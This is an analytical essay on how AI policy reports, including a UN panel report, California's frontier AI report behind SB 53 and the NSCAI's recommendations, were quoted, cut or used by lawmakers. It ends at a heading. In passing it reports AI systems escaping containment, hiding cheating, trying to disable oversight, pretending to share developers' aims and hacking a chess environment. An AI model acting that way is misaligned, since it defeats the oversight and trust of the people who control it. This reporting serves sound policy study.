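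The panel also gives its own version of the evidence dilemma: policymakers need evidence to govern AI, but by the time it is clear, "it may be too late to act on it". The panel leaves out the danger of acting too early, which Bengio and colleagues had included in February. The reports are separate, so this is not a misquotation, but a delegate who knows only the UN wording would think the dilemma is a reason to act.

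Bengio's comment in the press release, like the finding on biological weapons, describes a limit of knowledge. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes him as saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. A hurried reader could easily mistake this for a prediction.

The panel published the report to inform the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which opened in Geneva on Monday 6 July. The report came out the Wednesday before, so delegates had two full working days and a weekend between the launch and the meeting. The full report was available only in English and French, while the executive summary was also available in the other four official UN languages: Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Spanish.

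There is little evidence that states drew on the panel's report. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the dialogue, which brought together all 193 UN members, as "informed by" the report. The panel had used the same verb before the meeting to explain the report's purpose, so the phrase shows little beyond the report's official role. The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a statement delivered by an EU official in Geneva, opens with the meeting itself, the first at which all UN members had gathered specifically to discuss AI governance. A delegation that changed its position, or an agreed text that repeated a finding, would be better evidence, but no example of either has come to light.

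### The September statement and after

In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission issued a much more specific document, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked for mandatory testing of models before release, shared reports of serious incidents, and consideration of a new international body to set standards and verify compliance. The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore. The US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India did not sign, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The UK had commissioned the International AI Safety Report and India had hosted the summit that showcased it, so supporting the assessment evidently didn't commit either government to backing the call.

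The leaders based their case on recent events in which AI systems had escaped safety tests, exploited security flaws and gained access to real-world systems without permission. They also cited warnings from scientists and executives that progress could outpace the ability to manage the risks. Those warnings resemble Bengio's comment in July that capabilities were outpacing governments' ability to adapt, but many people had been saying similar things, so the resemblance doesn't show that the drafters consulted the UN panel's report.

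Bengio also relied on incidents. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, delivered on 23 September, began with AI agents that had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and hidden their cheating. Seven months earlier, the International AI Safety Report had described behaviour relevant to loss of control as rudimentary and confined to specific laboratory settings. That was a fair account of the evidence at the time, but an official who still relied on it in September would have been badly out of date.

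The speech also shows a limit of the rule against recommendations. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) identified Bengio as co-chair of the UN panel and reported that Bengio called for a shared system for reporting incidents and for international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. In the February interview, Bengio had been careful to separate personal views from those expressed as the report's chair, but someone reading the news in September could easily have taken these proposals for the panel's own.

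The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published in November, opens in more general terms, crediting "continuing efforts from policymakers, researchers, and AI companies" with laying the groundwork for cooperation. This wording doesn't show whether the drafters read either report.

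## California's frontier AI report and Senate Bill 53

In California, unlike in the international cases, anyone can trace how lawmakers used a report on AI in writing a law. Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned the report in 2024, and the Legislature passed a law in 2025 that mentions it. The Legislature publishes earlier drafts of its bills and the analyses that staff write for members before a vote. We can compare these documents with the report to see which of its words the drafters copied, which they left out, and roughly when.

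### From a veto to a law

Newsom asked for the report after vetoing SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. The bill covered AI models that took at least 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety protocols before training began, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, and hire outside auditors. The bill would also have created a state board to oversee the rules and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

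In his September 2024 veto message, Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered the largest models regardless of how people used them and was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". The same month, he asked three experts to lead a working group and write a report: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

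The group released a draft in March 2025, collected comments, and published the final version on 17 June. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) took their account of AI's capabilities and risks largely from the 2025 International AI Safety Report. Their executive summary has eight "Key Principles" and is followed by about 37 pages of argument. They write that experts disagree on how likely severe harms are, and that their report "does not argue for or against any particular piece of legislation".

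Wiener introduced the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB53* (2025) on 7 January, ten weeks before the working group published even a draft of its report. That version is a single sentence that states an intent to create safeguards for the most advanced models and says these may include the group's findings. By 8 July, three weeks after the final report, the bill contained detailed requirements and several sentences copied from the report. Newsom signed it on 29 September.

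SB 53 is much narrower than SB 1047 and sets no safety standard that a model has to meet. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarize their risk assessments when they release a model. Developers also have to report serious incidents to the state, and the law protects certain employees who report dangers.

### The principles in the law's findings

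Many laws open with legislative findings, in which the legislature states what it believes and why it is acting. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of the bill in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, has 16 findings. In finding (c), the Legislature declares that the working group "has recommended sound principles for policy in artificial intelligence". Findings (d), (e), (g), (h) and (i) repeat five of the group's eight principles, mostly in shortened form.

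The July wording in the table comes from *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 16 July.

| Principle in the report | July 2025 bill | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "Consistent with available evidence", policy should balance AI's benefits and material risks | No mention of evidence | (d) Same, but "material risks" becomes "the potential for material risks" |
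| 4. A good evidence environment can protect consumers, use industry's expertise and recognize good safety practices | Identical | (e) Identical |
| 5. Transparency has benefits "given current information deficits" and as part of "a trust-but-verify approach" | No "trust-but-verify" | (g) No "information deficits" either |
| 6. The key instruments are whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing | No third-party evaluations | (h) Same as July |
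| 7. Incident reporting helps governments monitor AI and modernize existing authorities | No modernizing of authorities | (i) Same, but "adverse event" becomes "incident" |

Finding (e) repeats all 24 words of principle 4, so whoever drafted it had the report's text, or at least its executive summary. The Legislature did not use principles 2 (use many kinds of evidence), 3 (early choices shape later ones) or 8 (design thresholds to fit their purpose) in the findings, although the law requires a yearly review of its thresholds.

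Some of the cuts look like ordinary shortening. For example, the law can set up incident reporting without a statement about modernizing other agencies' powers. The cut to principle 1 is a little more serious, because the original made the recommendation depend on evidence. The cuts to principles 5 and 6 both removed the idea that someone outside a company should check what it discloses. Finding (e) also lacks this idea. It copies a sentence from the report intact but leaves out the explanation beneath it, where Bommasani and colleagues call for ways to "independently verify safety claims and risk assessments".

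Bommasani and colleagues write that transparency is "often insufficient" and that making companies fully accountable also requires verification. Their report recommends outside checks on the companies. In finding (p), the Legislature also acknowledges that transparency is not enough, but it adds only that safety will partly depend on developers "taking due care".

The finding has the effect of selective quotation, even if the drafters only meant to match the findings to the bill. They introduced the working group's principles as sound, then repeated them without saying that they had changed them. Someone who knew the report only from the law would think that the group had relied on disclosure and whistleblowers. In the drafters' defence, they used no quotation marks, and because findings explain why a law does what it does, the drafters of a law that doesn't require outside evaluations have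 little reason to call them essential.

Readers of summaries could get the same impression. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a think tank's explanation of the law, describes the report as emphasizing whistleblower protections and alignment with leading safety practices. This description omits third-party evaluations too, although Bommasani and colleagues gave them their own section.

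### From "unclear but growing evidence" to "concern"

The bill's description of the evidence changed twice. Bommasani and colleagues draw on the International AI Safety Report to divide risks into two groups. The first includes scams, bias and privacy violations, for which there is clear evidence of harm. The second covers large-scale effects on jobs, AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control, for which they describe the evidence as "unclear but growing". Some experts think the risks in the second group are decades away, while others think they could harm whole societies within months.

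In a statement printed in the July analysis, Wiener wrote that the report had emphasized "the growing evidence for risk of severe harm", and then quoted its list of hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. He left out the report's word "unclear". The July bill also omitted it, in a finding that there was "growing evidence" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks of these kinds.

The word "growing" was accurate, since Bommasani and colleagues write elsewhere that evidence on weapons and loss of control had grown even since their March draft. But readers needed the word "unclear" to know that the evidence, though growing, was still too weak to settle the question.

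In finding (j) of the final law, the Legislature says only that "there is concern" about such risks. This wording no longer overstates the evidence, but it doesn't describe the evidence, because people can be concerned about a risk whether the evidence is strong or weak. After July, the Legislature added finding (o), which states that the report and testimony at hearings "reflect the advances in AI model capabilities" that could pose catastrophic risk. Neither finding mentions that experts disagree about how likely the harms are.

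### When third-party evaluations disappeared

In early September 2025, amendments removed a requirement for independent audits from SB 53. The phrase "third-party evaluations" was already missing from the bill's findings in the July text.

In their July analysis of SB 53, the committee's staff pointed out that New York's similar bill required audits, and that audits reflected "a key element of the Working Group Report" that SB 53 did not yet address. They quoted about a page of the report's argument for outside assessment, and its summary of public comments, in which people warned that the field had few qualified evaluators and no agreed standards. Wiener agreed to an amendment requiring yearly audits from 2030, which would give the field four years to grow.

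The committee printed the findings with its amendments but did not restore the missing phrase. For about seven weeks, SB 53 was set to require audits that its findings left out. The September amendments removed the audits and left that finding unchanged. The phrase was missing before the audits were removed, so it is less likely that someone deleted it to hide their removal. More probably, the drafters wrote the finding to fit a bill without audits, and nobody updated it.

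The drafters did rewrite another finding after July. The earlier version copied a sentence from page 21 of the report warning of "a significant information asymmetry" between companies that research their own products and the public. The report places that sentence under a heading that calls transparency and independent risk assessment essential. In the law, finding (f) replaces the warning about what companies keep to themselves with a statement that public trust would benefit from more information about AI's capabilities.

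Even with the audits, SB 53 would have followed only part of the report's advice. The auditors would have checked whether a company followed its own safety protocol. Bommasani and colleagues wrote mainly about people who test the models, and they distinguish contractors hired by a developer from third parties with no commercial ties to it. Companies' terms of service often prohibit such testing. Bommasani and colleagues discuss a legal safe harbour for independent researchers who test models in good faith, similar to the protection security researchers have. Neither the July analysis nor the September one lists such a protection among the bill's provisions.

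The September amendments also removed contractors, including outside testers and auditors, from the whistleblower protections. Large developers must still disclose how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new model, but a developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so.

### What the committee's staff read

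Studies of citations have found that officials may copy a reference without opening the source. A page number is better evidence of reading, because somebody has to find the passage. The best evidence here is in two analyses that the committee's staff wrote for members: the July one and a 29-page successor for a hearing on 11 September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). In the September analysis, staff cite these pages:

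| Report | Summary pages | Body pages |
|---|---|---|
| California report | None | 19, 21, 26, 29, 35, 36–40 |
| International AI Safety Report (2025) | 16–21, probably | 26–27, 38, 44, 72, 100–107, 123–126, 177 |

Every page that staff cited from the California report is in its body, because the executive summary comes before page 6. They also quoted a passage from the report's introduction without giving a page number. Pages 16 to 21 of the International AI Safety Report are probably part of its summary, because staff cite pages 17 to 21 for all the main categories of risk, while loss of control alone takes up eight pages later in the report. The footnote citing pages 123 to 126 refers to a one-sentence public statement about extinction, so staff presumably meant to cite the International AI Safety Report.

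The July analysis is even stronger evidence, because it also cites pages 12, 15, 27–28, 31 and 42 of the California report. Staff had therefore drawn on all six of the report's main sections within a month of publication. Page 42 is in a summary of feedback on the draft, which a casual reader would be unlikely to reach. Someone probably read much of the report, because the quotations are long and fit the points staff were making. However, a keyword search could have found some of these passages, and staff wrongly cited page 12 for a quotation about computing thresholds, a subject that starts on page 36.

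One citation of the International AI Safety Report is weaker evidence that staff read it. Staff cite that report for their descriptions of the three categories of risk, but most of the wording matches the California report. In both the analysis and the California report, loss of control means that models "operate in harmful ways without the direct control of a human overseer". Both also list the same seven systemic risks in the same order. Staff seem to have used the California report's summary of the international report and cited the original. They may have looked at the original pages too, but the citation doesn't show that they did.

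The California report also quotes the passage on the evidence dilemma, but without a page number, so whoever added "p. 177" to the analysis probably looked it up. Staff also quoted both halves of the dilemma, the risk of acting too early and the risk of waiting.

### Two quotations checked against the report

The first quotation comes from page 19 and concerns the tobacco industry. In the September analysis, staff justify the bill's transparency reports by quoting the report's argument that AI companies know the most about their models' risks and that sharing this knowledge would support informed oversight. Staff leave out the report's next paragraph, where Bommasani and colleagues write, "Transparency alone is insufficient". They conclude that somebody independent has to verify companies' claims, because tobacco companies misled the public even though evidence of harm was available.

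The report uses the tobacco example to argue for both disclosure and independent verification, but without this qualification the example supports only disclosure. SB 53 requires disclosure, and the Legislature had just removed independent verification from the bill. Staff had used the same shortened quotation in July, but they had also quoted the report's case for third-party assessment at length. In September, with the audits gone from the bill, staff dropped those quotations too, which made the shortened one more misleading.

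However, staff disclosed the change on the analysis's opening page, where the removal of audits comes first in the list of amendments. Later, they tell members that the audits "aligned with the Working Group's emphasis on independent evaluation". A member who read the whole analysis could learn that the Working Group had wanted more than the bill now offered.

The second passage staff quote, from page 21, is a warning that sufficiently capable AI systems may become deceptive and get around the mechanisms meant to oversee them. The warning is based on tests in which models tried to disable oversight, pretended to share their developers' aims, or hacked their environment to win at chess. Staff leave out a sentence shortly after the passage, where Bommasani and colleagues add that "none of these cases likely demonstrate immediate risk".

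This omission does less harm because the quoted sentence still includes "may", and staff explain earlier in the analysis that researchers saw such behaviour in research settings. Staff also report "considerable disagreement among experts", partly because there is little evidence. A member who read only the page with the quotation would miss these earlier explanations.

Staff also softened their claims as the bill shrank. In July they wrote that SB 53 incorporated "major provisions and recommendations" of the report, and in September that it incorporated "some". They changed a "holistic transparency framework" that would give insight into companies' processes to a "transparency framework" that would give "some insight". But the synopsis at the front of the September analysis still describes the bill as seeking "to implement the report's recommendations", while the more accurate "some" is on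 page 16, where fewer members will have seen it.

That claim could still be true even though Bommasani and colleagues declined to take sides on legislation. They wrote their principles for officials to use in new laws, and a bill can adopt their recommendations even if they don't endorse it. The problem is that the synopsis doesn't list the recommendations the bill leaves out.

### How the bill's opponents quoted the report

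The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups also relied on the report. In a letter reproduced in the September analysis, they opposed SB 53 unless it was amended, and asked that it follow the working group's findings more closely. They quoted a warning that thresholds based on a company's size could miss small developers with powerful models, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek. The warning was a fair objection to the $500 million revenue threshold. But Bommasani and colleagues write that a threshold based on revenue or number of employees may be appropriate if a law is meant to protect startups. In finding (k), the Legislature names protecting smaller companies as one of its aims.

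The letter's second quotation is more misleading than its first, because it uses a passage about public disclosure to object to confidential reporting. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. According to the letter, the working group "warns against this level of disclosure". In the quoted passage, Bommasani and colleagues write that companies can publish general details of risks without undermining security, but should be careful with specific vulnerabilities. Just below it, they write that companies can share sensitive commercial information with the government "at little risk" if the government keeps it secure. The report therefore supports the bill's confidential reporting requirement more than it supports the letter's objection.

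Supporters could be selective too. Anthropic, which develops frontier models, wrote that SB 53 implements the group's "trust but verify" approach "through disclosure requirements". Disclosure shows outsiders what a company says about itself, and whistleblowers can expose some false statements, but the law requires no independent check of what companies disclose.

### Did the report change the law?

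The July amendments offer the strongest evidence that the report influenced the bill. Staff quoted warnings by Google and OpenAI, reproduced on page 12 of the report, that their models were close to dangerous capability levels, and argued that the bill should make developers disclose the thresholds they use to identify such capabilities. Wiener agreed, and the signed law includes a version of that requirement. Staff also quoted page 31 on how governments can learn from incident reports, and the committee added an annual public summary of incidents. The signed law kept the summary but put a different agency in charge of it. Both provisions are good candidates for instrumental use because we can trace them from a page of the report to an amendment and then to the law.

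They are not conclusive. Staff may have decided on an amendment and then looked for a quotation to support it. Capability thresholds were already common in the industry, and Anthropic had published its own transparency proposal a week before the hearing.

Much of SB 53 also predates the report. SB 1047 already had whistleblower protections, safety protocols, a public computing cluster and a threshold of 10^26 operations. It also required developers to report incidents within 72 hours. SB 53 lets members of the public report incidents as well, which matches the report's advice to combine compulsory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users. This provision may have come from the report, but it is a small part of the law.

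Alternatively, Newsom may have commissioned the report to settle a dispute. He had rejected Wiener's first bill for lacking an empirical basis, and then chose the people who would provide one. Before the group had published any findings, Wiener promised to consider them. Copying the group's principles into the bill probably made it harder for Newsom to reject the new version on the same grounds. The signing announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025), called the law "responsive to the recommendations in the report". In the same announcement, the group's three leaders wrote more cautiously that the law "moves us towards" transparency and "trust but verify".

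The most informative cases are those where the report conflicted with the bill's opponents, and in most of them the Legislature sided with the opponents. Bommasani and colleagues call third-party risk assessment "essential", but the Legislature removed the audits. They also caution against the usual measures of company size, but the Legislature raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. According to the committee, both changes were made to address opponents' concerns.

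Both readings are probably right. The report probably helped most by giving Newsom and Wiener a shared basis for a second attempt, which depended more on who had written it than on any particular passage. Its contents then influenced some details that few people were disputing. The report did affect the decision, so its use wasn't strictly symbolic, but the Legislature was far from simply putting expert advice into law. The negotiations between the two offices might provide better evidence. Wiener thanked Newsom in the same announcement for "working with us to refine the legislation", but the public documents don't show who asked for which change.

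### The missing recommendation in SB 813

The Legislature took up independent checks again in SB 813, a bill by Senator Jerry McNerney that had passed the Senate and was before the Assembly in July 2026. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), written by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 1 July, is the main source on how staff explained the bill. As the bill then stood, a new state commission would write voluntary standards for auditing AI systems, with one tier for compliance with state law and a more demanding tier for best practice. The bill would not require any developer to have an audit, and it would take effect only if the Legislature also enacted AB 1405, which was meant to create a register of auditors.

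The analysis never cites the California report. Staff describe the audit requirement dropped from SB 53 and similar requirements in several other bills, and conclude that California had not yet enacted one. To argue for auditing, they cite a 2026 book, past investigations of biased algorithms, and an essay from the previous month by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They also discuss an Illinois bill that would require large developers to have yearly independent audits.

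The omission has ordinary explanations. The report was a year old, which is a long time in this field, and Amodei's call for compulsory testing was more topical. Different staff members signed this analysis and the September analysis of SB 53. The idea of audits also predated the report, since SB 1047 had included them in 2024.

Still, the report had described the problem that SB 813 addresses. In July 2025 the same committee quoted page 42 on the immature state of third-party evaluation and its lack of standards. In 2026 staff made nearly the same point by quoting a letter in which business groups called AI auditing "virtually non-existent". The committee may have absorbed the idea from the report and forgotten where it came from, which would be conceptual use. Or it may have heard the point from so many people that the report made no difference. The 2026 analysis fits both explanations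 equally well.

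## The US National Security Commission on AI and the defense bills

The report behind SB 53 offered principles, and California's drafters had to turn them into law. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) drafted legislation itself and timed its recommendations to a particular bill.

Congress created the commission in 2018 through the annual defense authorization act, which sets policy for the Defense Department. Congress and the executive branch nominated its 15 members. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. Executives from Amazon and Oracle also served, according to *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021), an article in the AI newsletter The Batch. The final report came out in March 2021. It is 756 pages long, according to *As National AI Panel Shuts Down, New Think Tank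 Emerges* (Miller, 2021), and is more than three times as long as the 2026 International AI Safety Report.

According to the preface of NSCAI's *Final Report*, the law required the commission to recommend ways to "advance the development" of AI for national security. A scientific assessment would have to leave open whether doing so is wise. Critics cited by The Batch argued that promoting military AI could drive an arms race. The commission also had to examine the risks of military use, but its instructions had largely committed it to supporting development, and it called its report "a strategy for winning the AI era".

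### From a memo to the defense bill

The commission decided early to give advice before its final report. It published 27 preliminary judgments in November 2019 and then a series of memos. The first memo, NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020), came out in March, shortly after the president's budget request, because Congress was then starting work on the defense bill for fiscal year 2021. The commission divided the memo into "tabs" that could each "stand alone as a discrete memo". Many recommendations end with a proposed action for Congress, and an appendix contains draft clauses. The commission's staff called these clauses their "best effort" and deferred to Congress on the final wording.

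The memo is more than 80 pages long, but nobody had to read all of it. For example, the proposal for a steering committee on new technology takes up about two pages of argument and less than two pages of draft law. A congressional aide could use those pages without reading the tabs on computer chips or military alliances.

The commission also had people to deliver its proposals to Congress. NSCAI listed two legislative affairs staff, and its executive director, Bajraktari, wrote in *Letter from the Executive Director* that members of Congress and their staff "worked closely with us". Commissioners testified on 17 September 2020, when the House and Senate each had their own version of the bill. According to the House Armed Services Committee's transcript, *Interim Review of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Effort* (2021), Schmidt told members that the commission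 had been working with them and their staffs to turn its ideas into specific recommendations. Another commissioner, José-Marie Griffiths, listed seven provisions on the government's AI workforce and urged Congress to keep them in the final act, whereas scientists who testify about an assessment usually explain its findings.

The commission promoted its final report in the same way. Four commissioners presented the report to two House subcommittees on 12 March, within two weeks of publication (Schmidt, Work and colleagues, 2021, *Joint Written Testimony*). The trade publication MeriTalk reported that by 23 March Representative Elise Stefanik was promising to put many of the final recommendations into that year's defense bill. The commission closed in October 2021, and its team moved to a new think tank backed by Schmidt.

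### One clause from draft to law

In its March 2020 memo, NSCAI proposed a new steering committee so that the military and the intelligence agencies would coordinate their work on AI. Its leaders would be the deputy secretary of defense, the country's second-highest military officer, and the deputy to the director of national intelligence. Officials in the same three positions had led a Pentagon panel that oversaw work on new military technology from 2014 to 2018. The commission acknowledged that officials could set up the new committee without a law, but it wanted one so that the committee would survive changes of leadership.

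The draft clause reached Congress almost unchanged. The House Armed Services Committee (2020) considered it in July as part of an amendment by Representative James Langevin, who chaired the subcommittee responsible for emerging technology. The committee listed the amendment as "NSCAI Recommendations for NDAA" (the defense bill). In both versions, the steering committee's duties include "providing credible assessments of emerging threats" and developing a "strategic vision" for organizational change and technology investments. Another section of the amendment, on training for the Pentagon's recruiters, keeps the commission's unusual phrase "a generalist's introduction".

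Langevin's version did make one important change, replacing the intelligence director's deputy with a Pentagon official, perhaps because other committees of Congress oversee the intelligence director. Congress then changed the clause twice more, as the text in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022, Section 216* shows.

| Version | Does the committee have to exist? | Who chairs it | End date |
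|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's draft, March 2020 | Yes | Two defense officials and the intelligence director's deputy | None |
| House amendment, July 2020 | Yes | The same two defense officials and the Pentagon's under secretary for intelligence | None |
| Defense act for 2021 | No, the secretary of defense "may" set it up | Nobody named | October 2024 |
| Defense act for 2022 | No, the secretary and the intelligence director "may jointly" set it up | The commission's original three | October 2025 |

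By the end of 2021, Congress had adopted almost all of the recommendation, including the three chairs, but both acts said only that officials "may" create the committee. Officials already had that power, so the acts added little. The commission had asked for a law to make the committee last, but the acts didn't ensure that it would ever meet.

### How many recommendations Congress adopted

By the best available count, the defense act for 2021 included 19 of the commission's recommendations. That count is the commission's own, and no independent one has come to light. Its former spokesperson, Tara Rigler, gave the number to The Batch, and the commission had earlier put it at "over 19", according to ExecutiveGov (2021). Neither source explains how the commission counted recommendations that Congress adopted only in part, so the 19 may or may not include the steering committee.

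It is also unclear how many of these ideas originated with the commission. MeriTalk lists the National AI Initiative Act, which coordinates federal AI research, among the commission's recommendations that Congress enacted. But when the House committee took up the measure in July 2020, it came from Representative Kendra Horn as an amendment separate from the two packages that carried the commission's name. Congress might well have passed it without the commission.

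Congress passed fewer than 100 laws of any kind in 2021, so The Batch's report that more than 190 laws included the commission's recommendations in that year alone is certainly wrong.

Work testified in September 2020 that the commission had published over 80 recommendations since its interim report, with more to come the next month. The 19 that Congress adopted in the first bill were therefore at most about a quarter of the total, and many of the rest were addressed to government departments. FDD (2025), a memo from a Washington think tank, cites a study of 51 national security commissions by the political scientist Jordan Tama. Those that did not follow a crisis generally had about 31% of their recommendations fully adopted. The AI commission did not follow a crisis either, and the first bill brought it fairly close to that share. Later bills probably added more.

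The AI commission's figure dates from 2021 and covers only what Congress wrote into law, so it is also weak evidence of what happened afterwards. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a similar body on cyber security on which Langevin served, has a successor project that checks every year whether the government has carried out its 82 recommendations. Ma (2025), in *2025 Annual Report on Implementation*, rated about 35% of them as fully implemented, down from 48% a year earlier. Recommendations can evidently stop being fully implemented after the government has adopted them.

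### What members of Congress had read

The defense act for 2021 became law on 1 January 2021, two months before the commission published its 756-page final report, so the report can't have persuaded anyone to adopt the 19 recommendations. If the commission deserves credit for their adoption, it is for the memos, the draft clauses and the people who promoted them. The drafters copied whole phrases, which makes this the clearest case of instrumental use among the AI reports, even though the final report played no part in it.

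Some members, or their staff, had read the memos. At the House Armed Services Committee hearing in September 2020, Representative Lori Trahan asked about a hiring scheme from the first memo. Representative Anthony Brown read out a passage from the second about research on language and gestures, and complained that there was almost nothing about diversity in the first. Representative Chrissy Houlahan quoted a sentence on why the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center should report directly to the secretary of defense. That sentence is on page 18 of the first memo, in the middle of the argument, and isn't in the summary, so somebody had read past the summary, though it may have been an aide. Houlahan wanted the commissioners to give the Senate reasons to accept the change, which was already in the House bill.

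Another exchange shows that a provision can move forward without a member knowing much about it. Representative Elissa Slotkin said she had been reading the recommendations and saw "a lot of suggestions", but had trouble understanding how to put them into practice. She asked what structural change would help, and Work pointed to the steering committee. The House committee had considered that proposal in July, in a package of 53 amendments that also covered plague vaccines and underwater ammunition. The first amendment in the package was Slotkin's own. She may have known about the steering committee and wanted to hear Work defend it. But one clause would be easy to miss in a package like that, or in the final bill, which ran to 4,517 pages according to Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021* (2021).

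The final report was available for the next bill, but its influence on that bill is hard to separate from that of the commission's existing contacts. Stefanik made her promise about three weeks after publication. She and her staff had worked with the commission for two years and would have already known many of the proposals, so she had little need to read the chapters first. NSCAI also put its draft legislation in an appendix, where a drafter could find it without reading the chapters. The long text may still have helped, because it let supporters say that a detailed study supported each clause.

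### What happened to the forecast about China

The commission's central warning, as paraphrased in GovCIO Media's *NSCAI Report*, was that the US risked falling behind in AI within the next decade because of advances by China and Russia. Such a forecast is difficult to make, and Schmidt and Work conceded in their introduction to the report, *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, that "much remains to be learned" about AI.

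Members of Congress had already heard a more urgent version. At the September 2020 hearing, Schmidt called China "a peer" in AI and said that "within a year or two is close enough to be a serious issue". He later told Representative Rick Larsen that the US was already the global leader and needed to stay ahead. These statements are consistent if the US had a close rival, but members couldn't tell from them how likely China was to overtake the US, or when. Schmidt said the commission had spent a lot of time discussing how close China was, but he gave only his own view, so the subcommittee didn't hear whether the other commissioners agreed.

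None of this appears in Langevin's amendment. Its five sections contain no legislative findings and do not mention China. They come closest when they require the steering committee to assess "emerging threats" and the investments of "adversaries". In one respect the lack of findings is an improvement on SB 53, because there were none in which Congress could misstate the evidence. Some of the provisions would also make sense under almost any forecast. For example, recruiters who hire programmers should know something about programming regardless of how far behind China is.

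But the forecast was the main argument for acting quickly, and someone who reads only the clauses can't tell how far each one depends on it. If the forecast proved wrong, Congress would have no guide to which provisions to reconsider. Most readers also couldn't see part of the evidence, because NSCAI sent its recommendations on foreign threats to Congress in a classified annex.

When the commission was unsure, it sometimes made no recommendation. In the March 2020 memo, it judged that the Pentagon's planned increases in AI research were "likely not sufficient" to keep the US ahead. But it wanted more time to study the Pentagon's priorities before proposing a figure, so it recommended no overall increase for the department, and the appendix has no clause for one. An aide who read only the draft legislation would not have known that the commission doubted the planned increases were enough.

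The commission recommended a figure for non-defense AI spending, and senators were still using it three years after the final report. In 2024, the Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate* urged Congress to reach the level in that report, "at least $32 billion per year", as soon as possible. The final report has a table of funding recommendations in an appendix, so the senators' staff could have found a figure without reading the argument for it. The commission had warned in the preface that assessing AI at a single point in time was "like trying to catch lightning in a bottle", and it had settled on the number before the release of ChatGPT, when both the technology and private investment in it looked very different.

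## What lawmakers quote in AI hearings and committee reports

Senators repeated the commission's $32 billion figure in a written roadmap, which their staff could check before it came out. At a hearing, a member of Congress usually has about five minutes for questions and answers together, and relies on whatever an aide, a newspaper or the witness has supplied. That makes a 300-page assessment hard to use. But hearing transcripts record both what witnesses said and what members repeated, so they show how a claim changes as people pass it on.

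### A hearing on AI and China

On 25 June 2025, the US House committee on competition with China questioned three witnesses: Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who represented an advocacy group; and Thomas Mahnken, who ran a defence think tank. The hearing lasted 100 minutes, and 14 members spoke. The transcript, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), shows that members drew on these sources:

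- Company research: two Anthropic experiments in which AI models turned on people, and Anthropic's index of how people use AI at work.
- Their own staff's work: the committee's investigation of the Chinese company DeepSeek, and a request for a blog post promoting anorexia, which Claude refused and DeepSeek's model wrote.
- News and opinion: a television clip of a Chinese robot dog firing a machine gun, a report that OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted to build a bunker, a Politico analysis of energy tax credits, and an op-ed that Representative Seth Moulton had written himself.
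- Academic research: the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu's work on tax and jobs, which Representative Ro Khanna said he had studied.
- Fiction: a clip from *The Matrix*, which Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi used to explain artificial general intelligence.

Nobody at the hearing mentioned the International AI Safety Report, which had come out five months earlier with the US Department of Commerce's name on it. Several members asked about loss of control, which the report covers in eight pages. The closest thing to an assessment that anyone cited was two think tanks' study of chip smuggling, which Beall, a witness, brought up. One hearing, especially one about China, can't show how often Congress as a whole uses the report.

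Anthropic supplied an unusually large share of the material at this hearing. Four members questioned its co-founder about the company's experiments, its index, his newsletter or a tax its chief executive had suggested. Casper and colleagues had warned that AI companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish. Here, the co-founder also explained to members what Anthropic's evidence meant.

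Members sometimes used a source without naming it. Representative Zach Nunn said that Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, intended to "lock in Chinese systems and standards into emerging markets before the West". In the same week, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, OpenAI's global affairs team published a piece arguing that Zhipu was helping the Chinese Communist Party "lock Chinese systems and standards into emerging markets" ahead of US and European rivals. The wording is so similar that Nunn or an aide had probably seen OpenAI's text or something based on it. The committee didn't hear that OpenAI, a competitor of Zhipu, had made a matching claim.

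### The blackmail test

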